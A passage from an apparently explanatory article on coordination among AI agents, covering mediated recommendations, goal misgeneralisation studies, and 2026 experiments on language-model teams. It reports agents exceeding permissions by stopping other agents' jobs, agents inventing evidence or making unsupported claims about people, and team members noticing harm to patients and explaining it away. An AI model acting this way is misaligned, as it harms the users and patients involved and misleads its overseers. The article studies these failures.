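Suppose a mediator tells both drivers to swerve half the time, and tells only one of them, chosen at random with equal probability, to swerve the other half. Each driver hears only its own recommendation. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so it earns 7 by obeying and would earn 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will also swerve with probability 2/3, so it expects 4.67 whether or not it obeys and has no reason to disobey. The drivers' combined payoff averages 10.5, the most that any mediator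 of this kind can achieve.

The recommendations have to be private. If both drivers knew that both had been told to swerve, each would go straight. A public signal can only help them choose among the equilibria they already had, so it can't raise the average total above 9.33. Even with private recommendations, the drivers fall short of 12 because each still wants to go straight when the other swerves.

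A binding agreement can close the remaining gap by changing the drivers' payoffs. If both accept a fine of more than 1 for going straight, swerving becomes the best choice whatever the other does, and together they earn 12 without paying the fine. If only one driver can visibly commit to going straight, that driver forces the other to swerve and earns 7, but the total is only 9, less than in the mixed equilibrium.

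Commitment can also make a sender partly believable without making it honest. In the 30% game, suppose the sender commits to always sending symbol 1 in state A and sending it with probability 3/7 in state B, and the receiver knows this rule. Symbol 1 then arrives in 60% of rounds, half of them in state A, so the receiver loses nothing by acting for A. If it does, the sender earns 0.6, twice what it would earn by being honest, while the receiver earns 0.7, the same as with no messages. Garrido-Merchán gives the same calculation for a prosecutor who wants convictions when 30% of defendants are guilty.

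A mediator can also collect private information from the agents before making recommendations, as a central module in a learned system might. This allows more outcomes than advice alone, but the agents then need a reason to report truthfully as well as to follow the recommendations, and training such a module does not by itself give them one.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

In all of these examples, the payoffs define each agent's goal. A trained agent may no longer receive any reward once deployed, so the goal it learned in training matters instead. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training.

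In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct, since the agent had only ever received it for reaching the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

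*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that is closer to a team setting. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot accompanied it and visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe that it was losing points. It coordinated extremely well with its partner but scored lower than it would have by standing still.

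Messages can lead a whole team to make the same mistake. Suppose a lamp always hangs by the victim's door in the simulator where the two rescuers train. The first rescuer learns to report which door has the lamp, and both learn to go there. Their messages carry information, each responds to the other, and they score 10 every time. They may even work well with strangers trained in the same simulator. If the lamp later hangs by the wrong door, both go through it and score −10. If one rescuer had learned to look for the victim instead, they would have split up and, with the smaller penalty for doing so, lost only 2 points. In this case, their agreement makes the failure worse.

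The rescuers in this example share a goal, because both would follow the lamp even where training never rewarded it, but they still do not do what their designer wanted. Conversely, one agent may do exactly what the designer wanted while its partner does not, and then the team has no shared goal.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that ordinary training can leave such a goal in place when situations that would expose it are rare. If the lamp hangs by the wrong door in 1% of training episodes, rescuers who follow it score an average of 9.8 out of a maximum of 10, so training that stops within 0.2 of the maximum may leave them following the lamp. If the lamp is wrong half the time after training, their average drops to 0.

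Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents on the situations where they fall furthest short of the reward they could have earned, a shortfall known as regret. Rescuers that follow a misplaced lamp score 20 points less than if they had gone to the victim, so training would keep returning to those episodes until they stopped following the lamp. The researchers prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In their maze experiments, existing versions were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The proof assumes that designers can create situations that reveal the wrong goal and that the reward is correct in them. For a team, those situations would have to include cases where the partner is wrong or its messages are misleading.

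Agents may also bring old goals into a new team. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Most of them trained on one object and then on another. When the agents later had to choose between two objects, often unfamiliar ones, their choices were fairly consistent, and they still favoured features of the first training object even if the second lacked them. The experiment tested only single agents, but if the same happens in teams, two agents with different histories could learn a perfect code together and still pursue different goals in a new situation.

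### Teams with a common goal and teams without one

Language-model agents already share English, so researchers can use them to test how far a shared language aligns a team. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system may not behave well even when each of its parts does. Two experiments from 2026 show this happening, one with agents that shared a goal and one with agents that served different people.

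*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The team had a project manager, who divided up the work, and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Each model typically had about 30 runs in each arrangement.

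Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 with the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. A team's behaviour on one task therefore poorly predicted its behaviour on another.

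More communication did not reliably fix the problem. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help on either task. The best arrangement combined a written safety specification with one programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and had permission to change any part of it. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task.

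Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. They recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so they statistically explained 84% of the original gap. This analysis can't prove cause by itself, but the success of the safety lead supports the explanation. The evidence was weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

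The comparison also does not directly measure fit with the designer's intent. The two instructions conflicted, so there was no correct balance between safety and cost, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard. A designer who cared more about cost might have preferred the team's program. The experiment does show that the same model can strike a very different balance when it works in a team, even though the team has the same two goals as the single agent and its members all use the same language.

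*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams of agents in which each agent worked for a different user and the users' requests competed for a shared resource. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers who needed their changes merged before a deadline, patients who needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of people placing joint orders or bookings. The paper compared the teams' results with those of a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three settings. The first two rows are percentages of the best possible value, and the last is the percentage of urgent patients seen in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

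| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams in the table could exchange messages. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget scored only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, so messaging clearly helped there. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (69.5%) on the same episodes, though agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes and the calendar.

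Much of the gap had causes other than the conflict between users. In the clinic, instructing the Opus 5 team to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised its score to 95%, above the coordinator's. With the computing budget, adding an agent that directed the others and was told to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. The users still wanted different things, but the agents now had a rule for deciding between them. Teams could already discuss such a rule in English before these changes, but they had usually failed to establish one.

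A team can also do well by the researchers' measure while overriding what some of its users asked for. In the computing task, agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario.

### Do readable messages reveal a team's goals?

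Readable messages make it much easier to find out why a team failed. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model go through every agent's transcript and support each judgement with an exact quotation. They learned from this that some agents had noticed harm to patients and then explained it away or left it to others. The final program's score would not have revealed this or suggested putting one agent in charge of safety.

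People can learn from a code that isn't in English. Nisioti and colleagues discovered the risky follower by comparing the two agents' tables of goals and messages. But they had complete access to both tables, which covered only 21 goals and 30 messages. The same comparison would be much harder with a large neural network whose messages change meaning with the situation.

Messages in plain English can also mislead the reader. In the joint orders and bookings studied by Paliskara and colleagues, 58% of episodes with Opus 5 teams and 53% of those with Sonnet 5 teams contained at least one claim about a person that the speaker's information did not support. Opus 5 made these judgements, including those about its own teams, and the researchers did not check them against human judgements, so the exact figures are uncertain. The crewmates in the Among Us experiment also invented evidence, even though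 they shared a reward.

Accurate messages can also give a false impression of what influenced a decision. In the same bookings task, the agent that placed the final order was sent the user's request in 94–99% of completed team episodes, but had it in its context when ordering in only 47–67%. Someone who saw in the conversation that the request had been passed on might conclude that the agent had chosen to ignore it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and made agents read their messages before ordering, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a plain rerun, so many of the apparent refusals probably occurred because the agent hadn't read the message.

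Misgeneralised goals are even harder to detect by reading the agents' messages. If the rescuers spoke English, the first might say "the victim is behind the left door" whether it had seen the victim or only the lamp. In training the sentence would always be true, and both rescuers would act on it correctly. To tell which goal they had learned, their designer would have to move the lamp and see where they went.
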